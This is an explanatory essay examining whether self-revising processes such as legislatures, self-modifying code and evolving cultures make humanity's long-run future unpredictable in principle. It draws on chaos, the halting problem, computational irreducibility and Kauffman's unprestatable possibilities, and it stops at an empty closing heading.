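# Whether self-revising algorithms make the long-run future of humanity unpredictable in principle

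## What is being claimed, and what does "in principle" mean?

Forecasts of humanity's long-run future cover such things as how many people will be alive, how they will govern themselves, and whether the species will survive. One view holds that nobody could make such forecasts over centuries or millennia, however much data and computing power they had, because the processes behind social change rewrite their own rules. For example, scientists revise how they judge results, legislatures amend their own procedures, and programmers use software to write software. The opposing view holds that the broad outline of the future depends much less on these details than it may seem, and that one can work out a good deal of it from present trends, competition and physical limits.

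Both sides borrow terms from computer science and biology. An algorithm is a finite set of rules that determines each next step of a process from its current state; long division is an example. An evolutionary process produces variants, selects some of them, and builds the next variants from those. A self-revising process changes the rules by which it will later operate. Evolutionary processes are often self-revising, but they need not be. For example, a computer search can mutate bridge designs and always keep the lightest without ever changing its own rules. A self-revising process need not be evolutionary either, since a committee can rewrite its rules of procedure without selecting among variants.

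### Rules that change rules

Suppose a parliament of 100 members decides everything by simple majority, including its own voting procedure. On Monday it votes, 51 to 49, to require a two-thirds majority for any future change to the procedure. The vote is valid under the old rule. On Tuesday the 51 regret the change but cannot undo it on their own, because they would now need 67 votes.

*Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues, 2025) discusses such cases through Peter Suber's work on self-amendment in law. A rule that serves as the authority for its own amendment looks paradoxical. According to the paper, such paradoxes disappear once time is taken into account. Monday's rule authorizes Tuesday's, so no rule has to authorize itself. Suber also invented Nomic, a game in which players can change the rules as a move. Its first rule is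 to obey the rules, and the players may repeal it. He noted that a program for checking the moves would be as hard to write as the game is to play, because someone would have to keep modifying it to match the changing rules. This is a small-scale version of the unpredictability claim, but it is an observation about a game, not a proof.

The software case is more literal. A program with access to the memory that holds it can overwrite its own instructions while it runs. Programmers once did this to save scarce memory. Most modern languages keep code and data apart, partly to prevent it, and software engineers avoid self-modifying code because they cannot predict what it will do. Researchers in artificial life, who study evolving populations of programs, want it for that reason. In their best-known systems, such as Tierra and Avida, small programs copy themselves and mutate, so the code keeps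 changing, but the designers have usually fixed the rules of mutation. In a system called EvoMachina, one component mutates other components, and another mutates the mutators, including itself.

A system can change its rules while the way it changes them stays the same, or it can change that as well. The parliament does the first when it passes a new speed limit and the second when it adopts the two-thirds requirement. Abramsky and colleagues think existing tools can model changes of rules up to a point. They describe a model economy in which a new firm occasionally combines inputs in a new way to make a new product, and each such product adds variables and equations to the model. They report no practical method for modelling changes to the rules of change. The lack of a method in 2025 does not show that nobody could ever build one, so it does not support a claim of unpredictability in principle.

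### Society as a computation

In *The Computational Power of a Human Society*, Wolpert and Harper (2025) give a fairly explicit way to describe a whole society in computational terms. They treat an occupation as a bundle of algorithms for dealing with other people and the natural environment, and they model each occupation as a machine. At every time step, each machine takes in its current state, what it observes of the environment, and the messages it has received from other machines, then produces a new state and a message. All the machines do this simultaneously for a fixed number of steps. Then the society acts on its environment and harvests energy from it.

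The society uses this energy in the next round. Keeping up many occupations, sending rich messages, and computing for longer between actions all take energy, so a society that has computed well can compute more. Between rounds, an "evolution function" updates all these quantities. The society's computation in one round therefore affects what kind of machine it is in the next, which makes the model self-revising in the sense above. It is a modest case, though, because Wolpert and Harper describe the evolution function as a single given function, so the rule by which the society changes its rules stays fixed.

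Wolpert and Harper call the paper exploratory and have not yet combined the model with data. They make no claim about unpredictability. A system can be a computer and still be predictable, as a pocket calculator is. Some of the questions they hope to answer are in fact about whether societies develop in predictable ways, such as whether occupations tend to appear in the same order in different societies.

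Not everyone accepts this description. Gabora (2013), in *Cultural Evolution as Distributed Computation*, distinguishes algorithmic components of cultural evolution from non-algorithmic ones, which she takes to be mostly the creative ones, and she models culture as a non-Darwinian communal exchange between minds. If she is right, theorems about algorithms do not apply directly to society. The future might still be unpredictable, but showing that would require a different argument.

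### The argument and the reply

Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Social life runs on self-revising processes.
2. The later rules of these processes depend on results that the processes have not yet produced.
3. No forecaster can obtain those results early.
4. Long-run outcomes depend on those results.
5. So nobody can predict long-run outcomes.

Premise 1 seems safe enough if it means that much of social life is like this. Abramsky and colleagues give the example of societies that invent technologies that alter their social structure, and the legislature is an undisputed case. Premise 2 follows almost directly from the definition of a self-revising process. Premise 3 introduces "in principle". People believe it for quite different reasons, which do not all prove the same thing.

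Opponents can grant the first three premises and deny the fourth. Nobody knows what voting procedure a given parliament will use in a hundred years, but whether the country will still collect taxes probably doesn't depend on it. A state that could not raise revenue would tend to lose out to neighbours that could, so a wide range of constitutional histories ends with some kind of tax. Physical limits work similarly, since a society cannot use more energy than its surroundings supply, however it amends its rules. On this view, a forecaster who ignores the details and follows only a few totals or averages (physicists call this coarse-graining) loses little that matters.

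Wolpert and Harper report data that fit both sides rather well. In present-day American cities, the number of distinct occupations rises with the logarithm of the population, so one can estimate how many a city has without knowing which they are. Ancient Rome, with about a million people, should have had around 400 by that relation, but inscriptions and texts record fewer than half that number. Part of the gap may come from the difficulty of classifying occupations consistently across two thousand years, but Wolpert and Harper think part of it is real, because the stock of knowledge has grown. A Roman who had found the relation in the cities of his own day and projected it onto ours would presumably have predicted far too few occupations, though he would have been right that bigger cities have more of them. Whether his forecast counts as successful depends on whether he was trying to predict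 the number of occupations or only that it rises with population.

### What a forecast consists of

A forecast has a target, a level of detail, a horizon (how far ahead it reaches) and a probability. The claim "Nobody can predict the long-run future" specifies none of these, and how plausible it is depends on what one chooses for each.

Suppose we want to forecast the size of the human population in the year 3000. Forecasting it to the nearest million is hopeless, while a forecast of "between zero and a trillion" is nearly certain to be right but nearly useless. Somebody might want a forecast between these extremes, and the question is how narrow an interval we can justify at a probability of, say, 80%. Predicting the name of the largest religion in that year looks much harder, whereas predicting the population next Tuesday is easy. An argument that rules out a forecast to the nearest million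 doesn't necessarily rule out a wider interval, which is easy to forget when the argument is about "the future" in general.

Abbott, Calude and Svozil (2015), in *A Non-Probabilistic Model of Relativised Predictability in Physics*, strictly define prediction. Their predictor is an algorithm that takes a finite measurement and outputs 0, 1 or no answer. An outcome is predictable relative to a set of measuring instruments if some predictor using one of them can give as many correct answers as one likes over repeated trials without ever giving a wrong one. Their simplest example asks what someone can predict about where a cannonball will land if they can measure the muzzle's position only to the nearest centimetre. A better instrument may make an unpredictable landing predictable. If no possible instrument would make an outcome predictable, it is unpredictable in the absolute sense.

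The definition makes predictability relative to a forecaster, and "in principle" is best read the same way. Something is unpredictable in principle, rather than just hard to predict today, if no forecaster of a stated kind could predict it, whatever data and computing power that forecaster had. The forecaster could be a person living in the society, or an observer outside it whose forecasts nobody in the society ever hears. Abbott and colleagues consider only the outside observer, since they require the predictor to work without interacting with the system it predicts.

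Their definition fits human history badly in two other respects. First, it deliberately leaves out probabilities. The roll of a die may be unpredictable in their sense to a player with ordinary eyesight, yet casinos reliably profit from dice games. Almost any statement about the year 3000 fails a test that allows no wrong answers, so the claim about humanity is interesting only if it also rules out reasonably good probabilities. Second, their test requires repeated trials, but history happens once. Abramsky and colleagues encounter the same difficulty in modelling. If a model of an evolving society can follow several paths and the record contains just one, nobody can tell whether the other paths were real possibilities or mistakes in the model.

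### Five obstacles

People who call the future unpredictable may have any of five obstacles in mind. The obstacles differ in what the forecaster lacks and whether unlimited data and computing speed would supply it.

| Obstacle | What the forecaster lacks | Would unlimited data and speed help? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Facts about the present | Yes |
| Chaos | Enough decimal places in those facts | Yes, for any finite horizon, if physics permits the measurement |
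| Computational irreducibility | A quicker way to the result than running the process step by step | Yes, by running the same steps on a faster machine |
| Undecidability | A single method that answers every question of some class | No |
| Unprestatable possibilities | A list of what could happen | No, if there are such possibilities |

Writers on the subject often conflate different rows, particularly chaos and undecidability. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012), in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, treat these as separate barriers. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) repeats the point that chaos amplifies ignorance of the starting point, while undecidability remains even for someone who knows the starting point completely.

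Chaos is the most familiar of the five and the easiest to show with numbers. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop the whole-number part, and repeat. Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and so on. Suppose the starting number was measured with an error of one in a million. The error doubles at each step. After 10 steps it is about one in a thousand, which is still tolerable. After 20 steps it has grown by a factor of 1,048,576 and fills the whole range from 0 to 1, so the forecast for that step is no better than a guess. An instrument a thousand times more accurate extends the forecast by only about ten steps.

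Abbott and colleagues analyse this same process in binary notation, where doubling a number shifts its digits one place to the left. The first digit after 50 steps is the 51st digit of the starting number, so anyone who has measured that digit can read off the answer. Over a fixed horizon, chaos therefore limits prediction only by requiring more precise measurement. Prediction becomes impossible in the strict sense only as the horizon goes to infinity. They add that heat and quantum uncertainty may set a real limit on the precision of measurements, though in most situations the limits are practical ones.

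According to *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?* (2013), even a tiny initial error eventually makes any chaotic system unpredictable, but the same is true of some perfectly regular systems. For example, two runners on a circular track whose speeds differ by one part in a million will be on opposite sides after about half a million laps. The difference is that errors grow faster in chaotic systems.

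However, it doesn't stop us from predicting long-run statistics. If the doubling process runs for 10,000 steps from a starting number picked at random, nobody can say where it will be at step 7,000, but it will spend close to 5,000 steps in the lower half of the range. In about 95% of cases, the count will be within 100 of 5,000. A few starting numbers behave differently, such as exactly 1/7, from which the process cycles through 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 forever and spends two thirds of its time in the lower half. But the chance of picking such a number at random is zero. Braverman and colleagues proved that a little outside noise can even make long-run statistics computable in some systems where no algorithm could otherwise compute them, though the same noise makes the next few steps harder to predict.

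This all assumes that the doubling rule stays in place. Suppose that at step 500 the process replaces doubling with another rule, chosen according to the digits it has produced by then. Tripling would preserve the even split between the halves, but halving would send the number towards zero and keep it out of the upper half from then on. A forecaster who cannot get those digits early can rely on the even split only if they know something about which rules could replace doubling.

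## Does rewriting its own rules put a process beyond calculation?

A forecaster who wanted those digits early could run the process, including the rule change, on a faster computer. People who think self-revision is a more serious obstacle to prediction usually appeal to computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which questions an algorithm can answer. Its best-known negative result is that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

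### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts to ten finishes. A program that searches for an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors, and stops when it finds one, finishes only if such a number exists, and mathematicians searched for centuries without finding any. It would be useful to have a checker that took any program and told us whether it would finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that nobody can write one. The proof goes like this:

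1. Suppose somebody has written a checker, H. Given the text of a program p and an input x, H always finishes, and it correctly outputs either "stops" or "runs forever".
2. The text of a program is a string of characters, so it can serve as an input. We can therefore use H to find out what p does when its input is its own text.
3. Write a new program, D, which takes a program text p and runs H on p with p as the input. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops at once.
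4. Run D on its own text. If H outputs "stops" for this case, D loops forever. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong either way.
5. This contradicts step 1, so there is no such checker.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because, if we list all programs down the side of a table and all program texts along the top, D does the opposite of the behavior recorded in each diagonal entry. If a real, imperfect checker gives an answer about D, we can still find out what D does by reversing that answer.

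Rice's theorem extends the result to nearly every question about what programs do. If some programs have a certain property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has that property. For example, suppose we had a checker for whether a program ever prints the word "extinct". We could take any program, delete its printing instructions, and add a last line that prints "extinct". The new program prints the word if and only if the old one finishes, so our checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length.

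Da Costa and Doria (2014), in *On an Extension of Rice's Theorem and its Applications in Mathematical Economics*, extend the theorem to large parts of everyday mathematics, including the mathematics that economists use. *Can economic systems be seen as computing devices?* (2009) draws on an earlier proof that game theory and the theory of competitive markets contain undecidable questions. So the halting problem matters outside computer science too. But these results are about theories of markets, and drawing conclusions from them about next century's prices requires a further argument.

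### Running a self-rewriting program on a fixed machine

A program that rewrites itself is exactly as hard to check as one that doesn't. A computer's processor repeats one cycle, in which it fetches the instruction at the current address, carries it out and moves to the next address. If the program has overwritten an instruction, the processor fetches the new version, but its circuits don't change. Turing's 1936 paper described a universal machine, a single fixed machine that can run any program supplied to it as text, including one that rewrites itself. For every self-rewriting program there is therefore an ordinary program that does the same thing, so a checker that worked for all ordinary programs would also work for self-rewriting ones.

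The same is true of the rules for changing rules. EvoMachina's mutators can mutate each other, but they run on a computer whose instruction set never changes. Suber's doubt about a program for checking moves in Nomic is justified if the players write their rules in English, but if they wrote every amendment in a programming language, one fixed interpreter could check all the moves, including amendments to the amendment procedure.

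Undecidability does not need self-revision either. In John Conway's Game of Life (1970), each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and a live cell stays alive only if it has two or three live neighbours. These rules never change, but Zwirn (2023) points out in *Explaining Emergence* that no algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out. Abramsky and colleagues list self-modifying algorithms among the promising ways to model self-referential systems, but a machine with fixed rules can run any such algorithm.

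The simulation argument requires that the new rules come out of the old state by some procedure that could be written down. *Chaotic Logic* (1994) gives the theorist George Kampis's definition of a "component-system", in which components built from a finite stock of permanent blocks act on one another to produce new components. If the rule for putting blocks together is explicit, a fixed program can simulate the whole system. Kampis also allows the rule to be implicit. The argument would fail if nobody could state the rule even in principle, but we would need a reason to believe that society works like this beyond the fact that its rules change.

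### Finite memory and unlimited time

The diagonal argument also assumes that programs have unlimited memory. A machine with 300 on-off switches that follows a deterministic rule and receives no outside input has 2<sup>300</sup> possible arrangements, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. After that many steps, it must have either stopped or returned to an earlier arrangement, and if it has returned to one, it will repeat itself forever. This is still true if the machine revises rules stored in its switches, because those rules are part of the arrangement. The halting problem for such machines is therefore decidable, because running one for 2<sup>300</sup> steps shows whether it ever stops.

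This does not help a real forecaster. A computer that had carried out 10<sup>18</sup> steps every second since the Big Bang would have done about 4 × 10<sup>35</sup> by now, and a society has far more than 300 switches. But it does show that undecidability in the strict sense does not apply to any closed, deterministic system of fixed size.

Defenders of the unpredictability claim reply that society isn't closed. Sunlight, volcanoes, viruses and asteroids all affect it from outside, and it can add to its own memory by printing books and building computers. This seems right, so the switch argument gives no reason to expect human history to repeat itself. But outside influences are a separate issue from self-revision. If an asteroid spoils a forecast, the forecaster lacked data about the asteroid, which would also have hit a society whose rules never changed. Added memory is a better point,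 though the supply of matter limits it at any given date.

By contrast, Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016) show in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* that, for computable systems and under their own definition of complexity, decidability puts an absolute limit on how far complexity can stably grow. If culture could go on becoming more complex forever, this would suggest that some questions about its ultimate fate are undecidable. The result would still concern endless growth, and hardly anybody asks for a forecast of the infinite future. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram likewise ties undecidability to the final outcome of a process after perhaps infinitely many steps. In one of his examples, 36 steps were enough to find out what happened to the pattern.

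Undecidability is a property of infinite classes of questions, so it cannot explain why we don't know the answer to a single question, such as whether more than a billion people will be alive on 1 January 3000. The answer is yes or no, so one of two very short programs, one that prints "yes" and one that prints "no", gives the correct answer, although we don't know which. Turing's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs over unlimited time, but it does not apply to a question about one society at one date.

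### No shortcuts

The claim that self-revision makes a process unpredictable might be easier to defend with an argument about speed than with undecidability. The diagonal argument has a version with a time limit. Suppose a program Q could tell, for every program and every large number t, whether the program stops within t steps, and could do it in far fewer than t steps. We could then write a program that runs Q on its own code and does the opposite, looping forever if Q outputs "yes" and stopping at once if Q outputs "no". Q is wrong in both cases, because the program never stops after a "yes" and stops well within t steps after a "no". So no general method can predict in far fewer than t steps whether any given program will stop within t steps. This result applies to finite periods, which makes it more relevant to history than the halting problem is, but it doesn't settle whether a particular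 process can be predicted faster than it runs.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram thinks that most interesting processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no shortcut for calculating their outcome without working through the steps. Wolfram, in *History [of computational irreducibility]*, says he had formulated the idea explicitly by 1984, after studying cellular automata.

The simplest cellular automata are rows of black or white cells. At every step, each cell's new colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. These three cells have eight possible colour combinations, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. Some of them are easy to predict. Under Rule 254, a cell becomes black unless it and both neighbours are white, so a single black cell grows into a block of 2,000,001 cells after a million steps.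 Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its neighbours is black. This produces nested triangles, which can be predicted with a less obvious shortcut. After 1,024 steps, a cell's colour depends only on the starting colours of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right. The same holds for every power of two, and a million is the sum of seven of them, so a forecaster can cover a million steps in seven jumps.

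Rule 110 looks no more complicated. A white cell turns black if its right-hand neighbour is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black. Otherwise nothing changes. Starting from one black cell (written 1), it produces the following rows:

| Step | Pattern | Black cells |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 11 | 2 |
| 2 | 111 | 3 |
| 3 | 1101 | 3 |
| 4 | 11111 | 5 |
| 5 | 110001 | 3 |
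| 6 | 1110011 | 5 |
| 7 | 11010111 | 6 |

Nobody has a formula for the last column, but some features of the pattern are easy to predict. It gains one cell on the left at every step and both its ends are always black, so after a million steps it will be 1,000,001 cells wide. Wolfram calls such regularities "pockets of computational reducibility".

Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that shortcuts should be rare because the forecaster is also a computer. In his view, a system and anyone trying to predict it, human or AI, carry out computations that are at most equally sophisticated, so the forecaster cannot systematically reach the result before the system does. This argument rests on what he calls the Principle of Computational Equivalence, which is a conjecture, though he often writes as if its consequences were established.

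Mathematicians have found it hard to prove that anything is irreducible. One difficulty is defining the term, because a program that merely takes slightly different steps from the process itself shouldn't count as a shortcut. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, call a function irreducible if every program that computes its nth value must pass through an intermediate result for each earlier value, from which that value can be recovered with very little extra work. They prove that if a process is irreducible in this sense, no calculation of its nth state is faster than simulating it. But according to Zwirn in 2023, nobody had proved that Rule 110 or any other function meets the definition. In *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013), Zwirn also cites work suggesting that whether a problem is irreducible may depend on how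 one represents it. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006), in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, find running times so awkward to compare that they use "irreducible" and "undecidable" interchangeably, "for lack of a better choice". This is convenient for studying automata, but it hides the difference between questions that take a long time to answer and questions that no algorithm can answer.

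Neary and Woods (2006) provide the best evidence about Rule 110. In *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, they show that the rule can imitate any ordinary computer without an enormous loss of speed, so predicting t steps of it is P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If many processors working side by side could drastically speed up one P-complete problem, they could do so for every problem in P. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible, but no one has proved it impossible. The result also doesn't rule out milder shortcuts, such as a method that takes the square root of the usual number of steps. And because it applies to arbitrary starting rows, the history that starts from a single black cell could still be simple. Moore (1998), which Neary and Woods cite,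 gives quick ways of predicting some non-linear automata, so a rule that looks complicated may not be irreducible.

Langton's ant shows that a process can look random for a long time and then become predictable. The ant walks on a grid of black and white squares. It turns left on a white square and right on a black one, and changes the colour of each square before leaving it. For roughly 10,000 steps its path looks random. Then it starts to build a straight road by repeating a cycle of 104 steps, and from that point anyone can work out where it will be a billion steps later. Zwirn notes that nobody has proved that the ant must build the road. Someone who had watched it for 9,000 steps would probably have called it irreducible at all horizons, and would have been wrong about the long run.

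### Wolfram on human history

Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History*, argues that "societal dynamics" are irreducible too, so even if people try to set up automated systems to take care of everything they want, something will always happen that the systems don't cover. In his view, anyone who cares about anything, including not going extinct, will eventually have to do something new. He therefore expects history to have no final state in which everything is automated or discovered.

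He also considers what would happen if people agreed on a constitution for AI systems and left these systems to run the world by it. He thinks nobody could foresee all its consequences, however carefully people drafted it. Letting the constitution evolve in response to events would leave the same problem, he says, because nobody could predict whether it would evolve in the right direction. So on his view, self-revision adds nothing to the existing irreducibility.

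The argument is weakest in its step from automata to society. The essay assumes that society is irreducible, and in one place says only that its dynamics are "presumably" so. According to Wolfram's historical note, governments began using predictions from linear models to steer their economies in the early 1950s, and by the early 1970s most people considered these attempts unsuccessful. Observers usually blamed the number of separate things to keep track of. Wolfram would look for a more fundamental cause, but the failures fit either explanation.

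Even if society is irreducible, that may not affect the forecasts people want. Wolfram says every irreducible system has infinitely many predictable features. He doesn't claim that these will include the interesting ones, but his own data suggest that some of them matter. Just over half of American jobs were in agriculture in 1850 and only a few percent are today, while construction's share has hardly changed. Big shifts in employment took decades, even after sudden inventions. Americans' use of time stayed rather stable over half a century in which computers went from almost nonexistent to more numerous than people.

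Wolfram makes a long-run forecast himself. He argues that no single "apex intelligence" can ever dominate everything else, because for any stated achievement, some possible program always does better. For example, for any time limit, some program runs longer than that before stopping. But the existence of a better program doesn't mean that anyone will find it, or that the system already in charge would let them run it. Wolfram allows that things could go differently in the shorter term, and the mathematics doesn't determine how long that might last.

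### Three orders of irreducibility

Beckage, Kauffman and colleagues think society is harder to predict than any automaton, and for a different reason. In *More complex complexity*, they distinguish three orders of irreducibility.

First-order irreducibility occurs in physical systems, where the possible states and the rules for updating them stay fixed. It comes from large numbers of interactions, although three bodies attracting one another can be enough to produce it.

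Second-order irreducibility occurs in living systems, where the rules and the possible states change as the system runs. The authors give three causes. The first is that the function of a trait depends on its surroundings. Feathers may have kept dinosaurs warm before they were useful for flight, and biologists believe that the swim bladder of some fish developed from lungs. The second is that evolution makes new traits, which then create new opportunities. Photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, which favoured organisms that could breathe it, and these organisms opened up many more ways of living. The third is that individuals of the same species differ. Some trees flower earlier than others of their species, and so may seed new ground sooner or lose more to a late frost. The equivalent in an automaton would be white cells that follow different rules even when their neighbours are the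 same.

Third-order irreducibility occurs in human societies, whose members can perceive what is possible and bring it about. Somebody had to imagine a network of linked computers before anyone could build the internet, which then made social networking sites and cloud computing possible. Beckage and colleagues think that law, government, music and art develop in the same way.

They concede that irreducibility does not rule out prediction, because a forecaster can predict an irreducible system by giving up information. Nobody can follow every molecule in a gas, but the ideal gas law relates its temperature to its pressure quite well. They therefore expect the three orders to differ in how much information a forecaster has to give up, with physical systems requiring the least and societies the most, but they do not measure the loss for any system. It is doubtful that this ranking holds in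 general. Demographers can estimate next year's births in a large country fairly closely, while no meteorologist can tell whether it will rain in a given town a year from today. The amount of information lost seems to depend on the question as well as on the kind of system.

The distinction between the first two orders is also shallower than it looks. Suppose each cell in an automaton carries a number from 0 to 255 for the rule it currently follows. With two colours, that makes 512 possible states per cell. One fixed table can then govern every cell by applying the rule with that cell's number to the colours and changing the number under specified conditions. Individual variation and changing rules are now part of the state, so the system is first-order. The authors would object that no algorithm can list all the functions a trait might come to have, so no table could include them all. But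 that is Kauffman's separate claim that evolution is not algorithmic, and changing rules do not establish it. The claim also fits poorly with the term "computational irreducibility", since evolution can hardly be computationally irreducible if it isn't a computation.

The third order relies on sentience, which Beckage and colleagues define as being conscious and self-aware and having free will. If free will means that a person's choices do not follow from the prior state of the world and its laws, then societies are unpredictable in detail by definition, but the paper gives no evidence that people have free will of this kind. Free will could also mean something compatible with determinism. Wolfram takes this view and says that a deterministic system can "seem free" because no calculation can predict its behavior faster than the system produces it. But then free will is an example of ordinary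 irreducibility and cannot justify a third order.

Consciousness may not matter much to the argument. Beckage and colleagues say that unconscious evolution also creates new possibilities, and they leave open whether a computer could be programmed to notice new uses for things. Wolfram thinks machines can easily produce originality, often with just a bit of randomness. Free individual choices also wouldn't necessarily make totals unpredictable, since an insurer can estimate how many of a million drivers will crash next year without knowing what any of them will decide.

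### Is the revision of theories computable?

A more recent argument concerns the theories people use to understand their society. In *Creative evolution in economics*, Devereaux, Koppl and Kauffman (2023) write that progress towards a more perfect theory in an open-ended system "is not computable", a result they credit to Doria, Devereaux and Koppl. An open-ended system is, roughly, one that never stops producing novelty. If the claim is true, no algorithm could determine which theories our successors will need, which would make the effects of those theories much harder to foresee.

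Devereaux and Koppl (2024) give a formal argument of this kind in *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems*. At each time, a person has a theory stated in a certain vocabulary, and the process is open-ended if new terms enter the vocabulary at every step. They call a later theory an "inessential" extension of an earlier one if everything in it can be derived from the earlier one. Their theorem is that the later theory is, in general, not inessential. The short proof is that an inessential extension would have the same vocabulary as the earlier theory, but an open-ended process by definition adds at least one new term. They conclude that people inside such a system cannot in general infer a path of revisions that leads to the complete theory of it.

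The novelty in the proof's conclusion comes entirely from its definition. More importantly, something can be computable even if it can't be derived from the current theory. Suppose a town builds one street a year and calls them First Street, Second Street and so on. The theory of the town in year 40 has no term for Forty-first Street, and next year's theory does, so the new theory counts as an essential extension. Yet the extension is easy to predict, and a program could print the whole sequence of theories. Devereaux and Koppl would presumably answer that real innovations don't follow a naming scheme and can't be listed in advance. They may be right, but their argument then depends on a premise that the theorem does not establish.

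Devereaux and Koppl also cite Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It shows that any consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic, and whose axioms an algorithm can list, leaves some statements undecided, so nobody can complete such a theory by adding axioms according to a mechanical rule. Turing studied sequences of ever stronger logics in 1939 and concluded that they could not wholly eliminate the need for intuition. But the undecided statements may be about arithmetic and have no bearing on whether a state collects taxes. The complete theory of the system, which people are supposed to be unable to reach, is also an odd target. The appendix describes it as consistent, complete and decidable, and requires its language to be rich enough for arithmetic. If the theory contains that arithmetic, Gödel's theorem implies that it doesn't exist.

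Other work suggests that open-endedness is compatible with computation. Devereaux and Koppl take their idea of novelty from *Defining and simulating open-ended novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016), which distinguishes new values of existing variables, changes to a model, and changes to the framework in which people build models. Only the last forces people to revise their theories in the way Devereaux and Koppl's argument requires. Yet the paper also proposes an architecture for simulating systems that generate open-ended novelty. If such a simulation worked, its inhabitants might be endlessly surprised, while someone outside it with a faster machine and a copy of the program could compute every surprise in advance. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues also define open-ended evolution for computable systems.

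In their 2024 paper, Devereaux and Koppl say that their central idea, that nobody inside an open-ended system can know everything that is possible in it, does not depend on computability. They also accept that people can correct their errors and improve their understanding when circumstances change slowly. This version of the claim is more plausible, and it would affect some forecasts much more than others. The question "How many people will be alive in the year 3000?" uses only words we already have, so we can state a forecast or a probability even if new vocabulary emerges later. But the answer may depend on things we have no words for yet, much as today's population depends on fertilizer and vaccines, which no forecaster in the year 1000 could have named.

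## Can the possibilities be listed in advance?

Someone who rolls a die can't predict the result but can list the six possible ones. Forecasters often do something similar, listing what could happen and giving each possibility a probability. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and several co-authors think this is impossible for living things and societies, because these keep creating possibilities that nobody could have listed in advance. They call such possibilities unprestatable.

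### Physics starts with a list

*No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (Longo, Montévil and Kauffman, 2012) begins by describing how physicists work. Physicists first choose some variables, which fixes the set of all states a system could be in, called its phase space. Then they look for a law that takes the system from one state to the next. A billiard ball's variables are its position and velocity. Newton's laws, the starting state and the edges of the table together entail the ball's path, much as premises entail a conclusion.

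Physicists can even handle a phase space that grows. In some gas models the number of particles varies, and in quantum field theory particles appear and disappear. Longo and colleagues say this causes no trouble, because physicists already know what kinds of particles there are. A new electron has the same properties as every other electron.

They think evolution is different. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

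1. To write a law of motion, one must first state the variables.
2. In evolution, the variables that matter are the functions of organisms' parts and the features of their surroundings that affect survival.
3. Evolution keeps producing new functions and new surroundings, and nobody can list these beforehand.
4. So nobody can write a law of motion for evolution, or state the boundary conditions needed to solve it.
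5. So no law entails the course of evolution.

Longo and colleagues say that the same goes for the economy, culture and history. Kauffman and Roli, in *Biology, not physics, holds the key to reality*, go further and conclude that no law fully governs the universe. This doesn't follow, because even if nobody can write a law about hearts and wings, the atoms in them may still obey the laws of physics. Longo and colleagues accept that physics might fully explain how an existing heart works.

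### Swim bladders and screwdrivers

Longo and colleagues' main example is the swim bladder, a sac that gives a fish neutral buoyancy, so that it can stay at one depth. On their account, water got into the lungs of some lungfish, leaving a sac of air and water that could then evolve to serve this new function. Once swim bladders existed, a worm or a bacterium could evolve to live only inside them. Selection had favoured the bladder because it helped fish to swim, and the new home for worms was a by-product. They say that the bladder "enables" the worm but doesn't cause it, since the right mutations may never occur.

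The adjacent possible is Kauffman's term for whatever could arise next from what already exists. Swim bladders entered it once lungfish existed, and worms that live in swim bladders entered it later. Powered aeroplanes entered it around 1900, when engines became light enough. The interviewer in Noema's *Emergence Is Not Engineering* describes the adjacent possible as states "waiting in the wings". This image is less radical than Kauffman's view, because actors waiting in the wings can normally be listed in advance.

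Longo and colleagues ask whether anyone could name all the new functions that parts of the human body might acquire over the next three million years, and they expect everyone to say no. Nobody can name all the environments our descendants might live in or tell which features of which organisms will matter there, and nobody who wrote a list could know that it was complete. These are good reasons to think that no person could write a complete list. But Longo and colleagues also claim that no algorithm could, because the uses of a thing are "indefinite and unorderable".

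Kauffman often illustrates this with a screwdriver. It can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, prop up a window or, tied to a stick, spear fish. Whole numbers have a natural order, so adding one always gives the next, but no such rule leads from the known uses of a screwdriver to the next use. He infers that no algorithm can list all its uses.

However, a list doesn't need a natural order. A simple program could print every possible string of letters and spaces, starting with the shortest. Any use that can be described in a finite English text would eventually appear, including spearing fish. The list would be useless, because nearly all of it would be gibberish and the program couldn't tell which of the other entries described real uses. So the hard part is recognizing the uses, not listing them. Longo and colleagues could reply that new functions may need new words, as they say about biological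 niches. But people can usually explain a new word using old ones, as in the description of the swim bladder above. With patience, one could probably explain online shopping to an ancient Roman. It's hard to know whether every future concept could be explained to us, and the screwdriver example doesn't settle that question.

### What if the forecaster knew every atom?

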